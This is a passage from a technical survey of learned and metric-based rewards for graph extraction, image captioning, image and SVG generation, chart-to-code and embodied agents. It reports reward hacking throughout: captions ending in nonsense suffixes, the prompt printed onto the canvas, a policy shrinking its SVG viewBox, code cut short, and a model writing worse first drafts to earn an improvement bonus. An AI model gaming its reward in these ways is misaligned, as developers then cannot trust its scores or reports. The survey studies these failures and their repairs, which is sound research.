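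The researchers designed one reward for each use of the graph. If the system answers from the triples themselves, a language model judges whether the correct answer follows from the triples that the search returned, and the reward is 1 or 0. If the graph serves as an index to the documents, the reward is the share of the relevant passages that the search finds:

$$R_I = \frac{|\text{Top-}k \cap D_{\text{gold}}|}{|D_{\text{gold}}|}$$

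The reward is again recall, but padding does not raise the score in the same way. The search returns exactly as many passages as there are relevant ones, so every irrelevant passage takes the place of a relevant one and recall equals precision. The policy also receives only the documents and not the question, which makes it hard to plant an answer in the graph.

Training the models that wrote the graphs raised the answers' average F1 over five question sets by up to 4.4 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 3.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Tsang and colleagues also checked the triples against the source text, which Chen and colleagues did not do. When they trained the 7B model with the judge's reward, recall rose on all four document collections. Precision fell slightly on one, from 98.5% to 97.5%, and rose on the other three, so the model had evidently not learned to fill the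 graph with false triples.

Rewarding the final answer directly worked less well. In one search method, using the answer's F1 as the reward lowered average performance from 37.96 to 35.71, whereas the judge's reward raised it to 39.38. Tsang and colleagues attribute the drop to noise, since small changes in how the system phrases an answer can change its F1 even if the graph is equally good. The judge's reward measures the graph's usefulness one step earlier, before the system phrases an answer.

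The study did not include a policy trained to match reference graphs, so it does not show that rewarding a graph's usefulness works better than rewarding its similarity to a reference. The approach also needs questions with known answers and relevant passages, runs a search for every sampled graph, and adapts the graph to one fixed search method that a later system may not use. Like RadGraph's extractor, the judge that checks the triples is a model whose mistakes the policy could learn to exploit.

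## Rewarding a match between image and text with CLIP

A model that captions photographs or draws pictures from a prompt needs a reward that compares an image with a text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, embeds images and texts in the same space, so a program can compute the cosine similarity between them. The reward compares a generated caption with the image, so nobody has to write a reference caption, and it compares a generated image with the prompt.

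### CLIP's training and the CLIP score

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million image–text pairs from the web, using the contrastive method described earlier for sentence pairs. In a batch of N pairs, let $S_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image i and text j. Training minimizes

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{S_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

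The first term is small when image i is much closer to its own text than to the other texts in the batch. The second compares text i with the images in the same way. The temperature τ controls how much closer the matching pair must be for these terms to be small.

The usual CLIP score for an image I and a caption c is

$$\text{CLIP-S}(I, c) = 2.5 \cdot \max\left(\cos(f(I), g(c)),\ 0\right)$$

where f and g are the image and text encoders. Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *L-CLIPScore*, explain that the raw cosines run from 0 to about 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 stretches them to a range of 0 to 1. It does not change which caption ranks first. Some image generators still train on the plain cosine, which is one of the rewards in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), and researchers have also used it to score an agent's camera view against an instruction.

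The loss measures only how well a text picks out its image from the batch. Suppose a batch contains a photo of a man riding a horse, and the other texts are about kitchens, buses and cats. The jumble "horse a man riding riding" identifies the photo about as well as a proper sentence does. With τ at 0.01, a similarity score 0.05 higher than a rival text's already gives odds of 148 to 1, so better grammar could reduce the loss by almost nothing. Word order would matter if the same batch also contained "a horse riding a man", but such pairs are rare. Web captions are also mostly ordinary phrases, so training seldom compares a sentence with a scrambled or repetitive copy of itself.

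Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) report in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* that, according to several analyses of CLIP's embeddings, the CLIP score largely treats a caption as a bag of words. The score also has no term for length, so a policy can keep adding words that fit the picture.

### Captions trained on the CLIP score

The standard recipe for captioning used to be next-word prediction followed by self-critical training on CIDEr, which measures n-gram overlap with several human captions and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. The human captions in COCO, the usual dataset, often mention only the most prominent objects, and models trained this way learned to do the same. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, replaced CIDEr with the CLIP score to get more specific captions. They trained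 a small captioning model for 15 epochs on next-word prediction and then for 25 epochs on each reward. For a photo of an airport, the results were:

| Reward | Caption |
|---|---|
| CIDEr | "a window of an airport with planes on the runway" |
| CLIP score | "several rows of planes parked outside a terminal window area with fog", later ending in "motion position area motionn" |
| CLIP score plus grammar | "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal" |

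The CLIP-trained model's caption starts with real detail and ends in nonsense. The model's captions for other pictures end in much the same way, and those for elephants by a tree and a man cycling past a train both finish with "motion stance ear stance". This looks like the universal suffixes that Yan and colleagues found under BARTScore. The suffix presumably raises the CLIP score slightly for almost any picture.

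To stop this, Cho and colleagues added a small network, the grammar head, that reads CLIP's text embedding and estimates the probability g(c) that a caption is well formed. Its positive examples were human captions. For negative examples, a program took human captions and repeated, removed, inserted, swapped or shuffled some of their words. The researchers trained the grammar head together with CLIP's text encoder, kept the original contrastive loss, and left the image encoder unchanged. Because a shuffled caption contains the same words as the original, the text embedding now had to carry information about their order. The new reward was

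$$R(I, c) = 2 \cdot \text{CLIP-S}(I, c) + g(c)$$

Building the grammar head required human captions, but computing the reward did not.

| Reward | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | CLIP score | Right image found first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (next-word prediction) | 110.3 | 32.5 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 38.2 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| CLIP score | 11.2 | 6.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CLIP score plus CIDEr | 124.6 | 37.7 | 0.772 | 24.4% |
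| CLIP score plus grammar | 71.0 | 16.9 | 0.793 | 35.8% |

The last column shows how often an image search with the caption returned the right picture first. Human captions did so 29.5% of the time, far less often than the captions with nonsense endings. But the search engine was another CLIP model and probably shared the reward's weaknesses, so this is a poor held-out metric. New annotations, in which people listed phrases about the background of each picture, provide better evidence. The CLIP-trained captions contained 20.8% of the words in those phrases on average, compared with 13.1% for the CIDEr-trained captions. The extra detail was therefore partly real, and captions trained with the grammar reward kept it, containing 21.8% of the words.

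Adding CIDEr to the CLIP score restored the text scores almost completely, but it also removed most of the gain in image search. The grammar reward left CIDEr well below its usual level. Some of that gap is harmless, because a correct detail that no human caption mentions also lowers CIDEr. People preferred the captions trained with the grammar reward in 51.0% of comparisons and the CIDEr-trained captions in 30.8%, with ties in the rest. The margin over the model trained only on next-word prediction was narrower, at 49.0% to 41.8%, and on relations between objects the two were practically level, at 44.6% to 44.2%. One would expect the smallest gain there, because a metric that mostly ignores word order gives a model little information about who is doing what to whom.

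### Turning gamed captions into training data

Moratelli and colleagues fixed the reward differently, with a method called Self-Cap. They first trained captioning models on two existing rewards, the CLIP score and PAC-S, a version of that score computed with a CLIP model fine-tuned on cleaner captions. Both models gamed their rewards, and the researchers collected their captions as negative examples.

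They then fine-tuned CLIP on batches of N images and 3N texts, with one real caption and two gamed ones for each image. The loss trained CLIP to place each image closer to its real caption than to any other text in the batch. The text-to-image part of the loss left out the gamed captions because no image is the right match for them. They used the fine-tuned CLIP model as the reward for a new captioning model.

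| Reward | Repeated words per caption | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| PAC-S | 5.1 | 40.7 |
| Self-Cap | 2.6 | 81.4 |

A model trained on CIDEr repeated about 1.4 words per caption, so Self-Cap removed most of the excess but not all of it.

The source of the negative examples made a large difference. CIDEr reached only 41.2 with captions corrupted by hand-written rules. It reached 57.3 with captions from the model that had gamed the CLIP score, 78.9 with those from the model that had gamed PAC-S, and 81.4 with both. Adding the rule-corrupted captions to these two sets lowered it to 60.4. Gamed captions contain the errors that the old reward failed to penalize, whereas hand-written rules may produce errors that no policy would make.

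Rule-made errors can still be useful, since the grammar head of Cho and colleagues learned from them and worked well. Moratelli and colleagues found that, with the same kind of image encoder, Self-Cap had higher text scores but slightly more repetition than the grammar reward, so the choice between the two is less clear than the ablation suggests. Self-Cap also collects gamed captions only once. A new exploit would require another round, much as *RIVAL* kept retraining its translation reward.

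Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because large vision-language models have since replaced the small captioning models they used. But the weakness was still present in 2025. Li and colleagues compressed CLIP from 338 million to 99 million parameters and used its score as a reward. Training on that score alone failed, but mixing it with an n-gram metric produced captions that did better on both n-gram and embedding metrics.

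Newer captioning rewards often test whether a caption is useful for a task. *Re³Cap* (2026) mentions work that rewards a caption if another model can answer questions about the image from the caption alone, and other work that regenerates the image from the caption and compares the two pictures. The first is like the graph reward in *AutoGraph-R1*, which also measured usefulness instead of similarity. A model can't answer questions about an image from a string such as "motion stance ear stance", so that string should earn nothing under the question-answering reward.

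### Writing the prompt inside the picture

When the policy makes the image, it cannot change the text, so bad grammar is no longer a way to game the score. But it can put text into the image. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to write SVG code, which describes a picture as a set of shapes. A program rendered the code, and CLIP compared the result with the prompt. SVG also has an element for displaying text, and the model learned to print the exact prompt on the canvas with it. (When the same paper rewarded copying a given image, the prompt was a picture, so this trick was not available.)

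To counter this, the researchers removed text elements that spelled out the prompt before rendering the image for scoring, and they added a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters as a second judge. The filter closes the shortcut for text elements. A policy could still draw the letters as ordinary shapes, although the paper does not report that any did. The filter could also penalize a legitimate picture, such as a stop sign with "STOP" on it. The second judge makes the reward less dependent on CLIP, but it can also read text in the image.

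Rodriguez and colleagues do not say how often the model printed its prompt before or after the repair, but their final scores give some indirect evidence that the repair worked. After training on photo captions, the model's score for matching the prompt rose from 3.63 to 3.95 out of 5 on a separate set of illustration prompts, as judged by a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model. CLIP similarity hardly moved, from 29.05 to 29.06, though it should also have risen if the model were still printing its prompts. The judge's score needs some caution because the paper is inconsistent about whether the judge was part of the final reward. One passage includes it, while another says the reward came solely from a 7-billion-parameter model. If the judge was included, its score was not a held-out metric.

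Earlier, in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion to match its prompts without using a CLIP score. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. Their method, DDPO, treats each of the 50 steps as an action and credits every step with the reward for the finished picture. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described the picture, and the reward was BERTScore recall, which measured how much of the prompt reappeared in the description.

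Training worked well on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The untrained model never produced that image successfully, but it improved after training on related prompts. It also improved on animals and activities outside the training set. Nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons as well. Black and colleagues suggest that this happened either because animals doing human activities are usually drawn that way or because LLaVA recognizes simple cartoons more easily. If the second explanation is correct, the change in style would be a mild form of gaming.

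When a prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the model wrote something resembling the number on the picture instead of drawing that many animals. In the published example, "sixx ttutttas" appears above eight turtles. LLaVA evidently treated the misspelled label as evidence of six turtles. The researchers had no general remedy and selected by hand the last checkpoint before the pictures deteriorated.

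Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack, a term from Goh and colleagues' *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). That study found that CLIP could mistake an apple for an iPod if the apple had a paper label reading "iPod" on it. This is probably because posters, packages and screenshots on the web often contain the words of their captions, so an encoder that responds to written words matches more images to their captions during training. A picture with the prompt written on it then scores well because CLIP's embedding does not clearly separate a word from what it names.

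This explains the SVG case fairly directly. LLaVA also uses a CLIP image encoder, so the same confusion probably contributed to the turtles, but LLaVA might instead have read the label and repeated it. Neither paper tested the cause. The distinction matters to a developer choosing a fix, because replacing CLIP with a model that reads text well would remove the confusion, but the shortcut would still work.

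### Prompt words in recent image models

*StepX-OPD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same habit in models not trained on the plain CLIP score. It combined the skills of three specialist models in one student, which learns to imitate each specialist on the prompts that suit it. Each specialist was trained on a different reward: GenEval, which uses object detectors to check the objects, counts and colours in a picture; the accuracy of written text; and PickScore, a version of CLIP trained on human preferences between images.

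The researchers then used prompts that neither requested nor forbade text and counted the pictures in which words from the prompt appeared.

| Model, based on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Pictures with prompt words | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21 | 0.711 |
| DiffusionOPD, an earlier way to combine the specialists | 218 | 0.902 |
| StepX-OPD | 94 | 0.890 |

A variant of StepX-OPD reduced the count further, to 84, still four times the base model's. The benchmark average, which covers GenEval, text accuracy, image quality and PickScore, rose sharply while unwanted text became ten times as common, so those four scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

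The specialist for written text is the most obvious possible cause, since its reward encouraged putting words into pictures and the student may have generalized that too broadly. PickScore, a descendant of CLIP, may also have contributed, and the two effects can't be distinguished from the counts. *GDRO* (2026) describes a model trained with a text reward that didn't involve CLIP, but instead measured whether a text-recognition program could read the model's lettering. The model enlarged and straightened the letters until they dominated the picture, at which point the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and other details disappeared.

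A developer can easily check whether a model has learned to write prompt words into its pictures. They can run text recognition on pictures whose prompts ask for no writing and count how often prompt words appear, before and after training. The count should use unfiltered pictures, since a filter like the one for SVG would hide the habit.

### Oversaturated colours and broken objects

CLIP can be a useful reward for an image model despite its faults. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) used the CLIP score as the reward in GRPO and found notable improvements in counting and in attaching the right attributes to the right objects, both known weaknesses of CLIP. The paper attributes this to GRPO comparing pictures only within a group. CLIP may be unreliable at determining whether a picture contains exactly four cups, but it can still help if it scores pictures with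 four cups above pictures with three.

In a test on ten counting prompts, CLIP consistently gave the higher score to the picture with the matching count. Ten prompts is a small sample, but the reasoning is sound as long as CLIP ranks the pictures correctly. The reasoning doesn't help if CLIP gives a higher score to a picture with the prompt written on it.

Wrong rankings are common for visual defects. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, which generates pictures token by token rather than by diffusion, on several rewards. One was HPS, which is CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences. The HPS score and a separate aesthetic score rose, while measures of whether the picture contained the right objects fell. The colours became oversaturated, which *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* also describes, and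 the scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps.

Objects also came out malformed, with examples including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. These defects appeared under every reward the researchers tried, including one based on an object detector, so CLIP is not their only cause. Combining HPS with the detector made training more stable, but the pictures remained oversaturated.

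To test whether the rewards reflected such defects, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. Each pair had one clean image and one visibly flawed image for the same prompt. Ties count as half in the table.

| Reward | Basis | Clean picture scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | Network on top of CLIP's image embeddings | 42% |
| HPS | CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences | 53% |
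| ImageReward | BLIP, another image–text model, trained on preferences | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | Vision-language model asked about defects | 80% |

HPS did no better than chance, ranking 108 of 202 pairs correctly. The aesthetic score was more often higher for the flawed picture. This test did not include the plain CLIP score, but fine-tuning CLIP on human preferences had evidently not trained it to detect an extra arm. A defect that comes with brighter colours may even raise the reward.

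ArtifactReward is the researchers' own repair. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probabilities of the two answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question on about 200 example pictures, so the method needs no large set of human ratings.

Adding this reward to HPS raised realism on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58. The untrained model scored 0.36, so HPS alone had improved realism by this measure, even though it also produced the defects. Agreement with the prompt barely changed, from 0.296 to 0.300. The aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, possibly because the pictures lost some of the vivid colour that HPS had rewarded.

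## Rewarding rendered code that looks like a reference image

A sentence describes only part of a picture, so a CLIP reward leaves much of the image unchecked. If the task is to copy a picture, the picture itself can be the reference. The policy receives an image and writes code to reproduce it, using SVG for a drawing, Python for a chart or Markdown for a table. People want the code because it is much easier to edit than pixels. A program renders the code as an image, and a metric compares that image with the original.

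Next-word training on reference code gives the model no feedback on what its own code draws, and it penalizes every departure from the reference code. A reward based on the rendered picture gives credit to any code that draws the right thing, but it can also reward code that draws the wrong thing if the metric doesn't detect the difference.

### Pixel error, SSIM and DINO similarity

The simplest metric is the mean squared difference between matching pixels:

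$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - y_i)^2$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the values of pixel i in the two pictures. Pixel error registers every change of colour but ignores shape. Suppose a chart contains a thin black line on white and the copy draws it one line-width too far to the right. The pixels where the line should be are wrong, and so are the pixels where it now is. Leaving the line out would halve the error, although most readers would prefer the shifted line. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Visual-to-Code Generation via Symbolic Rewards and Reference-Guided Code Optimization*, similarly object that a slightly different margin can ruin the pixel score of a correct program.

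Pixel error also rewards a blank page for matching the background, which fills most of the image in many charts. *Chart2SVG* (2026) therefore includes in its reward the Jaccard overlap between the foregrounds of the rendered and reference images.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of the two pictures instead of single pixels. For windows x and y, its common form is

$$\text{SSIM}(x, y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

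Here μ is a window's mean brightness, σ² its variance, and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two windows. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fraction stable when the other terms are near zero. The picture's score is the average over all windows. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) explains that the index combines similarity in brightness, contrast and structure, and that the basic version ignores colour. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) shows colour differences that barely affect SSIM and edges that score close to 1 despite large errors. If a chart's legend distinguishes two lines by equally bright colours, swapping those colours reverses the chart's message but leaves basic SSIM almost unchanged.

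DINO similarity is the cosine similarity of two image embeddings, usually from DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions. *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that such networks learn to ignore shifts and changes of scale. This helps them recognize a dog anywhere in a photo, but in a chart, a small shift or a different order of bars changes the data.

DINO scores also have a high floor, because even an empty picture has some similarity to the target. *Back2Struct* (2026) subtracts the empty picture's score for each target and rescales the rest. In *RefineSVG*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) instead give no reward for a DINO similarity below 0.3. Their untrained 3-billion-parameter model already averaged 0.69, so the threshold probably affected few outputs.

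### A policy that shrank its canvas

The project in which a model printed its prompt on the canvas also trained models to copy images. Rodriguez and colleagues took Qwen2.5-VL models that had already learned from 1.7 million image–SVG pairs and trained them with GRPO, sampling 64 drawings for each image. The reward was a weighted sum of a pixel term, a semantic term and a length term. For the pixel term, they rescaled both pictures to mean zero and variance one:

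$$R_{\text{img}} = \text{clip}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\left\lVert I_{\text{in}}^{\text{norm}} - I_{\text{pred}}^{\text{norm}}\right\rVert^2,\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

Expanding the square gives 2ρ − 1, or −1 if ρ is negative, where ρ is the correlation between the two pictures' pixels. A uniform change in brightness or contrast therefore doesn't affect the term. The semantic term was DreamSim, which combines embeddings from DINOv2 and two CLIP models.

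An SVG file declares its canvas size in an attribute called the viewBox. The scoring program originally rendered the file at this size and resized the reference image to match. The policy learned to declare a canvas of one unit by one unit, which shrank both pictures until they lost most of their content. The reward rose although the drawing had not improved.

The flaw was that the policy's output determined the conditions of the comparison. Rodriguez and colleagues corrected this by always rendering at the reference image's size and aspect ratio. A different metric would not have helped, because there was hardly anything left to compare. The policy could similarly exploit any other part of the scoring pipeline that depends on its output, so a developer should check which settings the program reads from the policy's code, including background colour and cropping, and fix their values in advance.

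### A length reward that shrank the code

After supervised training, the 3-billion-parameter model's code was on average about 2,500 tokens longer than the reference code. To shorten it, Rodriguez and colleagues added

$$R_{\text{len}} = 1 - \left(\frac{\max\left(0,\ L_{\text{pred}} - L_{\text{gt}}/2\right)}{L_{\text{gt}}}\right)^2$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ and $L_{\text{gt}}$ are the lengths of the output and the reference code, and clipped the result to between −1 and 1. In some runs the code became shorter and shorter until generation broke down and the output was unusable.

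The formula gives code of the reference length 0.75, while code half as long gets 1. The policy can therefore gain up to 0.25 by leaving out code, as long as the image terms fall by less than the length term rises. The paper says that the reward keeps rising below half the reference length, but the printed formula stays at 1 there. Either way, the length term does not discourage code shorter than half the reference length.

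Rodriguez and colleagues tried giving any output below half the reference length a reward of −1. This puts the worst possible length score right next to the best one, which may be why they found a gradual approach more stable. They started the length term at a weight of 0.1 and slowly raised it, so that the policy learned to draw accurately before it faced much pressure to be brief.

RefineSVG avoids most of the incentive through the shape of its formula. Its code-efficiency term is 1 up to 1.5 times the reference length, then falls along a cosine curve to 0 at three times that length:

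| Output length ÷ reference length | Rodriguez and colleagues | RefineSVG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 |

This term stops rewarding cuts well before the output is as short as the reference, yet RefineSVG's 3-billion-parameter model still averaged only 319 tokens per drawing. The way Liu, Mao and colleagues selected their test drawings implies that the references averaged more than 1,000. They see the shorter output as the removal of redundant code, and image quality did rise well above the supervised model's. But the pixel term may also have encouraged omissions, since a misplaced line can lower the reward more than a missing one. A developer who uses either formula should count missing elements as well as tokens.

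### How much the choice of image metric mattered

Rodriguez and colleagues compared rewards on the 3-billion-parameter model, using a test set of complex drawings. The edge versions of the rewards apply an edge detector to both pictures before comparing them. LPIPS measures the distance between the two pictures' neural network features, so lower is better, as with pixel error.

| Reward | Pixel error | LPIPS | SSIM | DINO |
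|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 7.48 | 17.44 | 78.40 | 92.60 |
| Pixel | 4.77 | 10.90 | 88.25 | 95.85 |
| Pixel on edges | 4.60 | 10.95 | 88.30 | 95.60 |
| Pixel, with and without edges | 4.50 | 10.95 | 88.25 | 95.65 |
| DreamSim | 4.90 | 11.30 | 87.90 | 95.90 |
| DreamSim on edges | 4.85 | 11.35 | 87.90 | 96.00 |
| Both edge rewards and length | 4.75 | 10.80 | 88.30 | 96.00 |
| All rewards | 4.55 | 10.75 | 88.45 | 96.00 |

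Every reward improved greatly on the supervised model, and the differences between rewards are small enough to be noise. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's recommendation of the full combination or its claim that DreamSim alone performs poorly. The SSIM and LPIPS columns are more useful than the others because no run optimized those metrics, whereas DreamSim contains DINOv2 and the pixel reward is a form of pixel error.

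Results on other collections were less reassuring. On emoji, the 7-billion-parameter model's pixel error improved from 6.39 to 4.93, but SSIM fell from 81.85 to 73.87. On icons, pixel error worsened from 6.16 to 7.38 and SSIM fell from 88.34 to 81.64, while DINO similarity rose from 85.22 to 90.04. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the icon results to the icons' thin black strokes, where a slight misalignment changes many pixels. But the supervised model drew the same icons and scored better on both pixel error and SSIM, so the strokes alone don't explain the decline. The policy may have become better at reproducing an icon's general look and worse at placing its lines.

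### DINO similarity on charts, tables and drawings

Liu, Ding and colleagues argue that DINO similarity is too coarse for code that must reproduce exact data. In their main example, a chart scores above 0.99 even though its colour bar, bubble positions and vertical axis are wrong. They also criticize TEDS, a text-based score for tables that counts the edits needed to turn one table's markup tree into another's. One table scores 0.92 on TEDS despite errors in its header structure and numbers.

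Their alternative, Visual-ERM, is an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model that looks at both pictures and lists the differences with a severity for each. The severities add up to S, and the reward is

$$r = 1 - \frac{S}{\max_j S_j}$$

where the maximum runs over the batch, plus 1 if the code renders. Liu, Ding and colleagues plotted the training rewards of chart models and found that the text-based and DINO rewards rose quickly and then levelled off, whereas Visual-ERM's kept rising. They read the plateaus as a sign of gaming.

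The curves are weak evidence for this, because a reward also levels off when the policy has learned all it can from that reward. Visual-ERM's curve is also hard to compare with the others because its scale depends on the worst output in each batch, so halving every output's total severity would not change the reward. Scores on separate benchmarks are more informative. The policy was Qwen3-VL-8B for charts and tables, and VinciCoder-8B, a model with supervised training on such tasks, for drawings.

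| Reward | Charts | Tables | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| DINO similarity | 76.1 | 65.3 | 86.3 |
| TEDS | – | 74.8 | – |
| Visual-ERM | 78.0 | 79.5 | 91.6 |

DINO similarity clearly harmed the table model, which makes sense because tables are mostly small text that a network trained to recognize scenes and objects can easily miss. The TEDS reward raised TEDS by 0.3 points on one benchmark, while the edit distance between the output and the correct text worsened from 23.2 to 31.6, which looks like gaming. For drawings, training on DINO lowered SSIM from 81.1 to 76.9 and left CLIP similarity about the same, so the pictures kept their general appearance but lost detail.

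On charts, however, DINO similarity produced 6.5 of the 8.4 points that Visual-ERM gained. A metric that cannot distinguish a nearly correct chart from a perfect one can still help a model whose charts have larger faults. The 0.99 example shows where DINO stops being useful, but a policy may start well below that level.

Liu, Ding and colleagues ran the comparison between DINO and Visual-ERM, the rival they are proposing, so the margins deserve some caution. They claim gains of 8.4 points on charts, 2.7 on tables and 4.1 on drawings. The figure for drawings matches the rise in SSIM, while the benchmark's overall score rose by 3.7. Visual-ERM also makes many mistakes. On the researchers' test of finding differences between pictures, its strict F1 averaged 0.42, the best of any model they tested, but was only 0.28 for drawings, where three proprietary models did better. With scores this low,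 the reward may miss many of a policy's errors.

### Checking the parts of a chart or page

Some developers compare lists of elements instead of whole pictures. *MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the policy's plotting code and intercepted its drawing commands to record the chart's type, layout, text and colours. The rule-based reward averages the scores for these four properties. It catches a misspelled label that DINO might miss, but it doesn't check the label's position. A chart with overlapping labels received the full reward of 1.

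To penalize such charts, Tang and colleagues added a score from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which compared the two pictures on six aspects, including clarity. With the rule-based reward alone, the trained model scored 84.8 on the rules and 78.6 in GPT-4o's assessment of the pictures. Moving a weight of 0.1 from the rules to Qwen's score changed these results to 84.3 and 83.7. Qwen's score alone gave 78.2 on the rules and 83.8 in GPT-4o's assessment, so each reward measured something the other did not. The small weight probably sufficed because GRPO magnifies small differences when the charts in a group get nearly the same score from the rules.

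MM-ReCoder also revises its chart after seeing the rendered picture. When Tang and colleagues gave a bonus for a second draft that was better than the first, the model began writing much worse first drafts. Only 64.5% of them ran, compared with 91.8% without the bonus. *IR4RL* (2026) also rewards progress between renders, though within a single drawing.

Zheng and colleagues make a similar case against relying on CLIP similarity between the two pictures. A chart with wrong axis labels and shifted data points scored 0.91 or higher, as did a web page with wrong prices and product names. Their model, UniCoder, keeps CLIP as one term of its reward and adds a term for exact attributes. A small language model extracts the text and colours from the policy's code and from the reference code, and the reward is

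$$R_{\text{attr}} = \frac{\sum_{a \in A_{\text{gen}}} \mathbb{1}[a \in A_{\text{ref}}]}{|A_{\text{ref}}|}$$

where $A_{\text{gen}}$ and $A_{\text{ref}}$ are the two collections of attributes. Adding this term raised the score for element positions on a web page benchmark from 0.875 to 0.925 and the colour score from 0.870 to 0.908. CLIP similarity rose only from 0.915 to 0.922, so a developer who monitored CLIP alone would have seen little of the improvement.

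The attribute term is also a form of recall, so it does not penalise surplus text and colours. If the program does not remove duplicates, a policy could earn credit twice by repeating a correct label. Zheng and colleagues report no such gaming, and the CLIP term gives some protection against visible clutter. But the extractor reads the code rather than the rendered image, so a policy could earn credit for a correct price hidden behind another element or placed outside the visible page.

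## Rewarding an agent's steps by their similarity to an instruction

Developers often want to reward an agent, such as a robot or a game character, before it has finished a task. One common method embeds the camera image, or a short stretch of recent behaviour, at each step. The agent's reward is the cosine similarity between that embedding and the embedding of a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". This lets developers reward kneeling without programming a test for it.

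Rewarding an agent at every step is riskier than scoring a finished text. The agent maximizes its return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A translation model that produces an overrated sentence is rewarded for it once per output, whereas an agent that finds an overrated situation can stay there, or keep returning to it, and collect the reward many times in one attempt.

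### Two starting points

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid using plain CLIP similarity to a single sentence per task as the reward. One of the researchers judged 100 episodes per task, counting an episode as a success if the humanoid held the right pose for at least half of its 100 steps. The humanoid succeeded every time at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% of episodes at putting its hands on its hips, and never at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. The simulated feet are round, so standing on one leg may be physically impossible. The researchers suspect that CLIP could not tell hands on hips or crossed arms from ordinary standing.

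These tasks suit the method unusually well because holding the pose is the whole task. An agent that stays in a high-scoring state is therefore doing what the designer wants.

The results also depended on the CLIP model and the rendering. The humanoid learned to kneel with the largest public CLIP model but never with three smaller ones. The models' ability to tell kneeling from other poses in labelled pictures had improved gradually with size, so that test did not predict the size at which training would start to work. With the simulator's original graphics, the humanoid knelt successfully in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle then raised it to 100%.

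Much of what CLIP encodes about a picture, such as the background, has nothing to do with the pose. Rocamonde and colleagues tried to remove it with goal-baseline regularization, which needs a second sentence for the neutral state, here "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the picture, each scaled to length 1, and let L be the line through b and g. The reward is

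$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}_L\, s + (1-\alpha)\,s - g \right\rVert^2$$

where $\text{proj}_L\, s$ is the point on L closest to s. If that point lies a fraction t of the way from b to g, and n is the part of s at right angles to the line, the formula becomes

$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-t)^2\lVert g-b\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\lVert n\rVert^2\right]$$

The reward is the ordinary cosine similarity when α is 0, and it counts only progress along the line from "robot" to "kneeling robot" when α is 1. Values in between give other differences less weight without ignoring them, which is sensible because the line may leave out something relevant. Regularization helped separate kneeling from other poses, mostly for the smaller CLIP models. It did not fix the three weaker tasks, where higher values of α made performance worse.

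A more recent variant, *Reward-Zero* (2026), subtracts 0.3 times the picture's similarity to the episode's first frame. This discourages the agent from doing nothing, but it also gives some credit for any visible change, useful or not.

At Google DeepMind, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compared the goal l with a list of alternative goals l′ that were also achievable in the environment:

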